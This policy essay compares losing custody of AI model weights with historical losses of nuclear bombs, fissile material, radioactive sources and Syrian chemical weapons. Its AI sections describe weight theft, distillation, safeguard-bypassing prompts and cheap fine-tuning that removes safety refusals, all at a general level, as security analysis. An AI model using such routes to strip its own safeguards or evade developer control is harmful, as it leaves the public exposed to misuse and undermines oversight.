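# Loss of custody: AI systems compared with lost nuclear and chemical materials

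## What does it mean to lose custody of a warhead, a chemical shell or an AI model?

A loss of custody occurs when a dangerous item leaves the control of the people responsible for it. Armies have lost nuclear bombs and chemical shells, thieves have stolen radioactive sources, and AI models have spread to people their developers never meant to have them. Governments have decades of practice in dealing with lost nuclear and chemical materials. How much of that practice carries over to AI is unclear, because a stolen model costs almost nothing to copy, does not decay and emits nothing that a detector could pick up. The last two differences are smaller for highly enriched uranium, which hardly decays and is hard to detect behind a little shielding.

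In 1945 the US Army signed a receipt for the plutonium that scientists at Los Alamos had prepared for the first nuclear test, and American rules still treat custody as something one department formally hands to another. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on keeping the arsenal safe, defines custody as responsibility for controlling access to a weapon and its movement. The department's *DoD Transportation of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2011) adds that custody may include accountability. Both definitions describe a duty that continues after a theft, since the service that loses a bomb still has to answer for it. To identify what is lost, it helps to define custody as the power to decide who holds and uses an item, together with knowledge of where it is. A custodian can then separately lose possession of the item, knowledge of its whereabouts, and the power to stop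 its use.

Iran's enriched uranium is a case where only knowledge of the material was lost. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, never possessed the uranium, but its inspectors tracked where it was and how much there was. Then Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. According to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026), inspectors had still not returned a year later, and the agency told its member states that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", its term for an unbroken record of the material. The agency no longer knows exactly where all of the uranium is, though Iran may.

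The owner of a stolen warhead loses possession at once and probably loses track of it soon after. Whether the owner can still stop its use depends on the weapon, because some American warheads have built-in protections. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. An active protection system senses tampering and destroys critical components without human involvement. A command disablement system is similar, but a person must trigger it. Under the transport rules, crews whose weapon has one are to use it if loss is imminent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that not every weapon has all of these protections. The owner of a stolen warhead therefore loses all three parts of custody if it is unlocked, but if it is locked, the thief cannot use it for the time being. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) accordingly lists loss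 and unauthorised arming as separate outcomes to prevent. An ordinary chemical shell has no coded lock, so whoever picks it up gains whatever capability it still has.

### Bomb material, radioactive sources and chemical agents

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms in a chain reaction. Bomb-makers use either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, so a state has to enrich it, usually in centrifuges, to roughly 90% for weapons. Part of the missing Iranian stock is enriched to up to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes enrichment as lengthy, difficult and expensive, and a thief who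 takes the finished material skips nearly all of it. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a "significant quantity", meaning the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

Radioactive sources are far more common than nuclear warheads and far less powerful. Most are small sealed capsules of a substance such as caesium-137, cobalt-60 or iridium-192, which hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to inspect welds. No quantity of these substances will produce a nuclear explosion. They do harm by irradiating people, who often don't know what they have picked up, or by contaminating a place after someone breaks the capsule open, by accident or in a "dirty bomb". Regulators call a source outside regulatory control an orphan source. The term covers lost, stolen and abandoned sources, as well as those that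 nobody ever registered.

Chemical agents are poisons that armies have loaded into shells, bombs and spray tanks. Mustard agent blisters the skin and lungs. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and victims suffocate. Chlorine and phosgene, the main killing gases of the First World War, attack the lungs and are still ordinary industrial chemicals. Unlike plutonium, most of these agents can be made from scratch by a competent chemist with the right ingredients, so theft is only one way to get them. A stolen shell provides an agent already made and packed with the means of spreading it.

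### What someone gets with a model's weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of weights, which runs to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable computers can run the model.

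They can also do so without paying for any of the training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for it to process more than 15 trillion tokens.

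Even this understates the saving, because developers spend most of their money finding out what works. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went into the final training runs of released models. Spending has grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which covers more than training, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

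According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things: hardware to run the model, and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The hardware is a real obstacle for the largest models. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the added risk of misuse from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

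Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, since both are slow, costly steps that turn an input into something powerful. On that analogy, stolen weights correspond to stolen bomb material. But they see no obvious nuclear parallel to weights becoming public. Bomb designs are also information that is easy to copy, but a design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because the builder still needs uranium or plutonium. Someone with published weights and moderate expertise has already got past the hardest step. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws the comparison, also lists the difference between intangible software and physical material among the comparison's significant limits.

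Because weights are information, a thief takes them by copying, which leaves the developer's own file in place and the service running. A stock count that would reveal missing plutonium would find nothing missing here. The developer still possesses its model but doesn't know about the second copy and can't control what its holder does with it. RAND thinks the size of the file makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, but that helps only while the copying is under way. If the developer misses it then, a later stock count won't reveal the theft.

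A tamper-proof hardware module for a model's weights might serve as something like a warhead's lock. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security, and such a module came eighth. It would protect the weights while they stayed inside it, but not a readable copy that had already got out.

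Developers have two kinds of safeguards, and neither works well once the weights are lost. Some sit outside the model, such as filters on what users type and what comes back, monitoring for abuse, and the ability to close an account. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without them. The rest come from safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This training adjusts the weights, the same numbers that encode everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has them can adjust them again. This further training, called fine-tuning, is cheap. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. It also has to be done only once, because a skilled team can remove the refusals and give the model to people who could never have done it themselves.

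Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist hostile fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites tests in which the best methods for making a model durably forget dangerous knowledge lasted only several hundred steps of such fine-tuning, which is short compared with training a model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though they warn that the model may lose some useful abilities. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with the question, and filtering protects only if the developer did it before losing custody of the weights.

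### Routes out of the developer's hands

The most direct route is exfiltration, in which an intruder copies the weights out of the developer's systems. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025. By early 2024, however, RAND had counted at least one leak by insiders or partners, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, raises the further possibility that employees might release weights because they believe nobody should restrict access to the technology. A developer cannot reverse any of these losses once copies are circulating. Hosting sites can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has downloaded it can upload it somewhere else.

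A developer ends up in the same position when it deliberately releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download. From the day of release, it can no longer stop the model's use. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot reverse the release.

An organization can also lose custody of a model by losing the device it runs on. Smaller models run on drones, robots and phones, and someone who captures the device may be able to read the weights from its memory, unless encryption or tamper-resistant hardware prevents it. This is the AI case most like losing a shell, because there is a physical object to recover. Recovering a shell ends the loss, but after recovering a drone, an army may have no way to tell whether someone copied the model in the meantime.

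Distillation lets an outsider copy some of a hosted model's capability without stealing any files. The outsider sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without ever obtaining the original's weights. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. A developer that detects distillation can cut off the accounts to limit further copying, but it cannot take back the answers already collected or the model trained on them.

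The remaining route is unauthorised use of a hosted model, where someone uses stolen credentials or prompts that bypass its safeguards while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer still possesses the model, may detect the misuse, and can revoke access. This is the only route a developer can properly close after the fact, although closing it does not undo harm already done.

### From loss to end

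A loss of custody can have up to five stages: the item leaves custody, the owner discovers that it is missing, it reaches someone able to use it, that person uses it, and the danger ends because the owner recovers the item, it decays, or countermeasures make it much less harmful. Many losses never get past the first or second stage. The order can also vary. The first sign of a missing radioactive source is sometimes a patient with burns, which means that someone was harmed unintentionally before the loss was discovered.

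American policy on nuclear weapons focuses on the time between when a weapon is lost and when it reaches someone who can use it. If guards fail to keep an intruder away from a weapon, the Department of Defense requires them to take whatever action is necessary to regain control immediately. That rule is sensible for a single heavy object that has to travel by road, but with AI model weights there may be no such delay. If a rival state's intelligence service steals the weights, a capable user has them immediately, and the theft may not be discovered for months, if ever.

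The danger therefore depends heavily on who receives the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats public release of a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction as more dangerous, possibly far more, than theft by a rival superpower, because release puts the model within reach of terrorists. A state that steals a model has some reason to keep it to itself, and while it does, few people can misuse it.

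The cases differ most in the last stage, ending the danger. A recovered warhead is no longer a threat, and some lost materials become less potent over time even if nobody finds them. An AI model's file does not wear out, and its owner can rarely be sure of having found every copy. The remaining option is to limit the harm a stolen model can do, for instance by patching software flaws it could exploit or having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

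## What happened when nuclear weapons, bomb material and radioactive sources went missing?

The United States had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, according to a Department of Defense count reprinted in *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980*. The count includes fires and crashes in which the crews never lost track of a weapon, as well as bombs that fell into the sea. None of the accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, according to Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a handbook for a military medical course.

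The department does not appear to have published a total for weapons it never recovered. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows*, an unofficial list, counts six. The accident summaries in Reese's handbook describe five whole weapons that were never recovered: two that a transport plane dropped in the Atlantic in 1957, and one each in 1958, 1959 and 1965. Five is a minimum, because the department kept the details of another accident, in the Atlantic in spring 1968, secret. Neither figure includes the warheads lost with Soviet submarines.

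At least four of the five missing bombs could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Many early American bombs needed a removable capsule of nuclear material, which crews often carried separately or left behind. The two bombs dropped in 1957 had no nuclear components installed, and the transport plane landed safely with the only capsule on board. In March 1956, a B-47 bomber disappeared over the Mediterranean with two capsules in carrying cases and no bombs. Those capsules would have been more useful to a bomb-maker than most of the missing bombs. An extensive search found no trace of the aircraft or its crew.

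### Lost and mislaid weapons

The best-documented of the missing bombs lies off Tybee Island, Georgia. On 5 February 1958, a B-47 on a simulated combat mission collided with a fighter near Savannah. The fighter pilot bailed out, and the bomber's crew tried three times to land but could not slow the damaged aircraft enough. They were carrying a 7,600-pound hydrogen bomb, and its conventional explosive, about 400 pounds of it, might have gone off in a crash landing. With permission, they dropped the bomb into the shallow water of Wassaw Sound and then landed safely, and nobody died in the accident.

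About 100 Navy personnel and an Air Force bomb-disposal squadron searched three square miles of water with hand-held sonar and drag cables. After more than nine weeks the Air Force declared the bomb irretrievably lost. It reopened the case in 2000 at a local congressman's request, and its Nuclear Weapons and Counterproliferation Agency reported its findings in *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment* (2001). Part of the evidence that the bomb had no capsule was a transfer-of-custody receipt dated the day before the flight. The agency also checked whether the bomb could have been a later version with a built-in capsule, and found that conversions to that version began only in March 1958.

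Engineers from two weapons laboratories estimated that the bomb, if it survived the impact, is standing nose down with its tail 5 to 15 feet below the seabed. A new search might have to cover as much as 20 square miles, and the Navy's salvage experts thought it very unlikely to succeed. Search and recovery together would probably cost more than $5 million. Disturbing the old explosive during recovery might also set it off. The Air Force recommended leaving the bomb in place.

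Three years later a retired officer, Derek Duke, reported unusual radiation readings in the sound. A 20-person government team went out with four boats to take samples (Garamone, 2004, *Interagency team checking for H-Bomb lost in 1958*). The Air Force later attributed the readings to naturally radioactive minerals. The bomb has been missing for 68 years, although the Air Force has always known to within a few miles where it fell.

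A search on land also failed. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs smashed into waterlogged farmland. Excavators dug down 50 feet but did not recover a part that contained uranium. The Air Force gave up on recovering it and instead bought a legal right over the land, so that anyone who wants to dig there needs permission.

The bomb lost in the Philippine Sea in 1965 seems to have been complete. On 5 December an A-4 attack jet carrying it rolled off an elevator on the aircraft carrier *Ticonderoga* and sank with its pilot. The Navy recovered nothing. Deseret News' *U.S. admits losing H-bomb near Japan in '65* gives the bomb's yield as one megaton, equal to a million tons of TNT, and the water depth as 16,200 feet.

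The Pentagon kept this loss secret until 1981, when it published an account that placed the accident more than 500 miles from land. In 1989, after *Newsweek* ran the story, the Pentagon confirmed that the bomb lay about 80 miles from Japan's Ryukyu Islands, as The Washington Post's *U.S. Confirms '65 Loss of H-Bomb Near Japanese Islands* (1989) reported. The ship had been sailing from Vietnam to a port in Japan, which banned nuclear weapons from its territory. Officials said the bomb posed no danger at such a depth, which may well be right, but the people living nearest to it had no chance to ask about the risk for more than two decades.

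The Air Force got back all four hydrogen bombs that fell at Palomares, Spain, in some form, but the accident left lasting plutonium contamination. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above the village, killing seven of the eleven crew members. One bomb came down intact on land. Another sank in 2,850 feet of water, and the Navy took 80 days to bring it up, according to Brookings' *The Palomares “Broken Arrow”, January 1966*. The conventional explosive in the other two detonated on impact, scattering plutonium over about 2.3 square kilometres.

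The design of these bombs kept both blasts from becoming nuclear explosions. High explosive surrounds the nuclear material, and the detonators must fire simultaneously for the shock wave to squeeze the material evenly into a mass that can sustain a chain reaction. A crash or fire sets off the explosive at a single point, so the shock wave blows the bomb apart and scatters its contents. This harms the surroundings but is far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

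American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Palomares to South Carolina and ploughed over contaminated land further out, but they left a good deal of plutonium behind. The European Commission's *Verification under the terms of Article 35 of the Euratom Treaty* (2019) describes four zones, 40 hectares in all, that were still contaminated. One had never been cleaned because it was discovered only after the original operation. Spain had halted its own planning until it could get a binding agreement with the United States, and in 2023 it was still pressing Washington to remove the contamination (The Irish Times, *Spain urges US to remove residue of nuclear bomb accident*, 2023).

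The effect on people's health is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Public Health Risk Assessment* reports that Spanish doctors have given annual examinations to about 150 people who lived in Palomares at the time. Some 1,600 Air Force personnel took part in the clean-up, and *How the US Military Scrambled to Recover a Missing Bomb* reports that they had little protective gear. In 2016 *The New York Times* identified 40 of these veterans and found that 21 had developed cancer. The 40 were not a random sample, however, and cancer is common among men of that age. Plutonium is harmful mainly when inhaled as dust, so the troops who shovelled the soil were probably in more danger than anyone walking past the fences today.

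Two years after Palomares, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the American air base at Thule in Greenland. One of the seven crew members died. Fire destroyed all four bombs, so there was no intact weapon to find or steal. Over four months, workers removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. They left behind an unknown amount of contamination, though samples from the area later gave normal readings. The Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air that year, partly because of these two accidents and partly because the flights were expensive and missiles could do much of their job.

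In August 2007, a ground crew at Minot Air Force Base, North Dakota, loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realising that they still carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew the next day to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where airmen spotted the mistake. Nobody searched for the warheads, because for about 36 hours nobody in the Air Force knew that they had left their bunker. All six came back and nobody was harmed. The Air Force had possession of the warheads the whole time, but its guards and procedures did not protect them while everyone believed that the missiles were unarmed.

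The immediate deaths and injuries in weapons accidents came from the crash or the conventional explosive. In August 1950 a B-29 carrying a bomb without its capsule crashed at an air base in California, and 19 crew members and rescuers died in the crash or when the explosive went off. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina, and the blast injured several people on the ground. Reese counts only two accidents, Palomares and Thule, that spread nuclear material widely.

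This record is reassuring about the design of the weapons, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when somebody takes one, because nobody did. The missing bombs left custody but never reached anyone able to use them. They ended up in deep water or mud, where even a navy that knew roughly where they were could not reach them or chose not to try.

### Bomb material

Bomb material has gone missing in places where people could have taken it. The most notorious American case involved NUMEC, a company that processed highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 government auditors found that more than 90 kg of the plant's uranium was unaccounted for, even after allowing for known losses. That is at least three IAEA significant quantities.

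Some Central Intelligence Agency officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged anyone. Another possible explanation is that much of the uranium stuck to pipes and floors or left the plant in its waste, as happens to some extent in every factory of this kind. More than sixty years later, the public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. Unlike the Air Force, which knew when a bomb was missing, investigators at Apollo could not establish that a theft had taken place.

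After the Soviet Union collapsed, there was a different worry, that poorly paid workers would steal material and look for buyers. The IAEA has collected reports of such cases since 1993 in its Incident and Trafficking Database, which covers all nuclear and radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), most seizures of material suitable for weapons have involved grams, but a few involved kilograms, the last in 1994.

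In December 1994, Czech police found about 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague. Earlier that year, German police had seized 363 grams of plutonium from a flight arriving in Munich. These are among the largest seizures on record, and each was less than a tenth of a significant quantity.

Reports of incidents involving nuclear material have declined over the long term, but this does not show that the smuggling threat has faded. Seizures only involve sellers who were caught, and the people most able to complete a sale are the least likely to be among them. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded, and says an illicit nuclear market is hard to describe accurately. Most of the traffickers it knows about were opportunists with little money or technical skill, and some were passing off ordinary material as radioactive. Over the past decade, a few have appeared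 better organised and have had a record of similar crimes.

### Iran's unverified uranium

The Iranian stockpile is far larger than anything police have seized. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb, and the uranium would normally need further enrichment first.

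The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate of Iran's stockpile on a single day in 2025, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out, though news reports often give it as the current amount. The agency told its members in September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. Iran may have moved the uranium or enriched some of it further, and the bombing may have buried or damaged part of it. Most of it may also still be where it was.

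Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should check material of this kind every month, so by November 2026 they had missed about seventeen checks. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 because of the fighting. Iran has since let them into sites that escaped the bombing, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but not into any of the bombed ones. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that Iran wrote to the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks and threats against it. Iran also claims that the agency would pass secret information to the countries that attacked it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

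With no inspectors on the ground, the agency has turned to commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it described images showing vehicles going regularly to and from the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran has stored enriched uranium, as well as activity at the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. The agency said it could not confirm the purpose of this activity without going inside.

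The agency's report of November 2026 shows that it has lost track of an enrichment plant as well as the stockpile. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. If the plant survived and has working centrifuges, Iran could have both the missing uranium and a place to finish enriching it. Also in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

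Nobody has shown that any of this uranium has left Iranian hands, but this is the largest recent gap in anyone's knowledge of bomb material, and it opened in a programme that inspectors had been following closely. Unlike a smuggler with a few grams, who has to find a buyer and much more uranium, Iran already has the uranium, the engineers and years of experience with enrichment.

### Radioactive sources

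Radioactive sources go missing far more often than bomb material does. From 1993 to 2025, states reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's database. About 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, 60% involved other radioactive material, and the rest involved mostly contaminated goods and scrap. The agency classes 359 incidents as connected, or likely to be connected, with trafficking or malicious use, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The intent is unclear in another 1,120, and the remaining 3,147 were probably unrelated to either. Typical examples in this last group are illegally discarded sources and sources found in scrap metal.

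The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55% of these, or about 400, happened while the material was in transit, and the owners have not recovered the material in more than 59% of those cases, or roughly 240. The share of thefts in transit has risen to nearly 70% over the past decade. Thefts are very rare compared with the 20 million shipments of nuclear and radioactive material that the IAEA estimates take place every year.

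These figures are rough. States report voluntarily, and in 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older cases. A country with poor records may not notice that a source is missing, so a lack of reported incidents does not show that a country controls its material well.

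Most thieves seem to want the metal or the equipment. Devices that contain a radioactive source can look valuable as scrap or for resale, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The thief may not know there is anything radioactive inside. One of the worst radiological accidents on record began this way in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987.

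Around the end of 1985 a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia moved to new premises. It took one treatment machine and left behind another, which contained a caesium-137 source. Its licence required it to tell the licensing authority, but it did not. Demolition workers later pulled down part of the building, and the machine stood there unsecured. On 13 September 1987 two people looking for scrap removed the assembly that held the source, took it home and tried to dismantle it. They damaged the capsule and sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the material inside glowed blue in the dark.

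Friends and relatives came to see the source over several days. It held less than 100 grams of caesium chloride, a powdery salt that dissolves and spreads easily. Several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. The IAEA's *Radiation sources* reports that some people daubed the powder on their skin or ate with it on their hands. Within about five days, several had stomach and bowel symptoms, which nobody at first recognised as radiation sickness. One of those affected suspected the capsule and took its remains to the city's public health department. On 28 September a physician recognised the signs of overexposure. The next day a physicist confirmed it with a detector and began evacuating the area.

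Fifteen days passed between the theft and the alarm. Doctors admitted 20 people to hospital, and four of them died within four weeks. Bennington-Castro identifies the dead as Maria Gabriela Ferreira, her six-year-old niece and two junkyard employees. The four received estimated doses of 4.5 to more than 6 gray, the unit for radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. Two other patients with similar doses survived. The IAEA's full report, *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988), adds that 28 people suffered radiation burns. Health workers at a stadium checked about 112,000 people for contamination and found it on or in 249 of them.

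The contamination spread well beyond the people who had touched the powder. Surveyors found seven main hot spots around the junkyards and one more by flying a helicopter over more than 67 square kilometres of the city. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, and 200 people had to leave their homes. Heavy rain had carried caesium further, and much of it settled on roofs. Workers demolished seven houses, stripped topsoil and removed more than 275 lorry loads of waste, about 3,500 cubic metres. The clean-up lasted until March 1988 and involved more than 700 people.

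The scale of the clean-up was partly a political choice. Under public pressure, officials set stricter limits than the IAEA thought radiation protection alone would justify, and the agency attributes the large volume of waste to those limits. Even with looser limits, cleaning up a few handfuls of powder would have taken months. The same four people would also have died, because they received their doses before the authorities knew about the theft.

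Goiânia was unusual in its contamination, but other lost sources had already killed people in similar ways. The IAEA listed 17 fatal radiation accidents between 1945 and 1987. Of the 59 people killed, 29 died at Chernobyl, and 19 of the 59 were members of the public. Besides Goiânia, the list includes weld-inspection sources that went missing in Mexico City in 1962, Algeria in 1978 and Morocco in 1984. In Morocco, a labourer picked up a small metal capsule and took it home, and eight people died. The doctors who treated the family did not at first suspect radiation.

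In December 2001, three men collecting firewood near the village of Lia in Georgia found two warm metal objects in the forest. The snow around the objects had melted, and the men slept beside them to keep warm. The objects were strontium-90 sources from Soviet generators, which used the heat of radioactive decay to power remote equipment. All three fell ill within hours. Two developed severe burns, and one died more than two years later. No custodian raised an alarm about the sources, because the Soviet Union, which had installed them, no longer existed.

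In 2025 American customs officers detected caesium-137 in shipping containers of frozen shrimp from Indonesia. Investigators traced it to Cikande, an industrial area west of Jakarta, where a plant that melted scrap metal stood near the shrimp processor. Most likely, a lost radioactive source had gone into the furnace with the scrap, and the caesium had escaped with the smoke and dust. Indonesian authorities found contamination at about twenty other factories and treated nine people who had caesium in their bodies. Nobody is known to have died, and the shrimp that American regulators tested contained far less caesium than the level at which they normally intervene. Without the detectors at the ports, the contamination might have kept spreading unnoticed.

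In these cases the source mostly harmed the people who had found or bought it, along with their families and neighbours. None of them meant to hurt anyone, and hardly any knew what they had. Deliberate use of lost material has been much rarer. In 1995 Chechen separatists buried a package of caesium-137 in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it, but they did not try to disperse it. No one is known to have used a lost nuclear weapon, and no terrorist is known to have built a bomb with stolen uranium or plutonium.

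The death toll stayed low because the lost weapons were out of reach and the people who came across radioactive sources were not trying to make weapons from them. Neither protection came from the custodians, who often learned of a loss late or could not reverse it. Both protections would be largely absent after the theft of an AI model, because a thief would copy the model's weights deliberately, knowing what they were. A closer comparison would be a radioactive source held by someone who understood it and intended harm, but there are very few recorded cases of this.

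## What happened when chemical weapons were lost, abandoned or captured?

In most known cases, lost chemical weapons have hurt people who came across them by accident, as lost radioactive sources have. Old shells and drums have burned builders, fishermen and bomb-disposal troops, often decades after an army left them behind. In Syria, by contrast, the government kept or rebuilt part of an arsenal it had promised to give up, and went on using it.

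### Syria's undeclared weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. His government had to declare its whole programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. It declared 26 sites. An international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026).

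Syria's declaration was incomplete. Sarin bombs fell on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and on Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people in the second town. The OPCW found the Syrian air force responsible and in 2021 took away Syria's voting rights, which it had never done to a member before, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) recounts. The air force also dropped cylinders of chlorine, which is so common in industry that removing declared stocks could not have kept the government from getting it.

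Inspectors suspected early on that Syria was hiding something, but they didn't know where to look. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 26 problems with Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons since 2014, of which Syria had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Under the treaty, a state lists what it owns and inspectors check the list. If they find traces of an agent where the state says it never had any, they know the list is wrong, but they can't tell from the traces where the rest is.

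The inspectors could not search anywhere else without help from the government that was deceiving them. The OPCW proposed holding talks in May 2021. Syria replied in August, suggested October, and then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The treaty allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The false declaration held up for so long mainly because Assad still controlled the sites, the papers and the people who knew the truth.

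He lost that control in December 2024, when rebels overthrew him. The new authorities wanted to cooperate but knew little more than the inspectors did. Lennie Phillips, who once led an OPCW team in Syria, told the UN Security Council that the new authorities had "no institutional knowledge" of the programme, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria's Chemical-Weapons Programme*. They had taken over the territory and any weapons on it from officials who had little reason to tell them where to look. The OPCW had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared.

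Some of those sites were in ruins. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that after Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons stocks to keep them from people its foreign minister called "radicals". The bombing may have kept weapons from looters, but it also left inspectors to search through rubble and unexploded bombs.

The search relied on documents, interviews and physical samples. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents, and by June Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages. Interviews with former weapons experts supported the OPCW's view that Assad had not declared everything, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Inspectors also found chemical warfare agents in samples from corroded, buried barrels.

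Evidence was still disappearing. Syria had told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they were gone when inspectors visited in late January. At a scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces of metal that may have come from the cylinders. In March they had to leave Syria because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, and they resumed their visits only after security improved.

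In May 2026, a team visited undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. The OPCW reported "dozens" of bombs and rockets, with chemicals stored separately. Syria's delegation counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said searchers had also found raw ingredients for sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026).

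*Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, reports that the bombs were of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets of the type fired at Ghouta. A matching type doesn't prove who fired a particular rocket, and Russia, Assad's former ally, complained that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. But the find is hard to reconcile with the claim that Assad had declared everything. The new government stood to gain from the find because it wanted Syria's voting rights back, which it has since regained. Its account is more credible because OPCW inspectors took part in the search.

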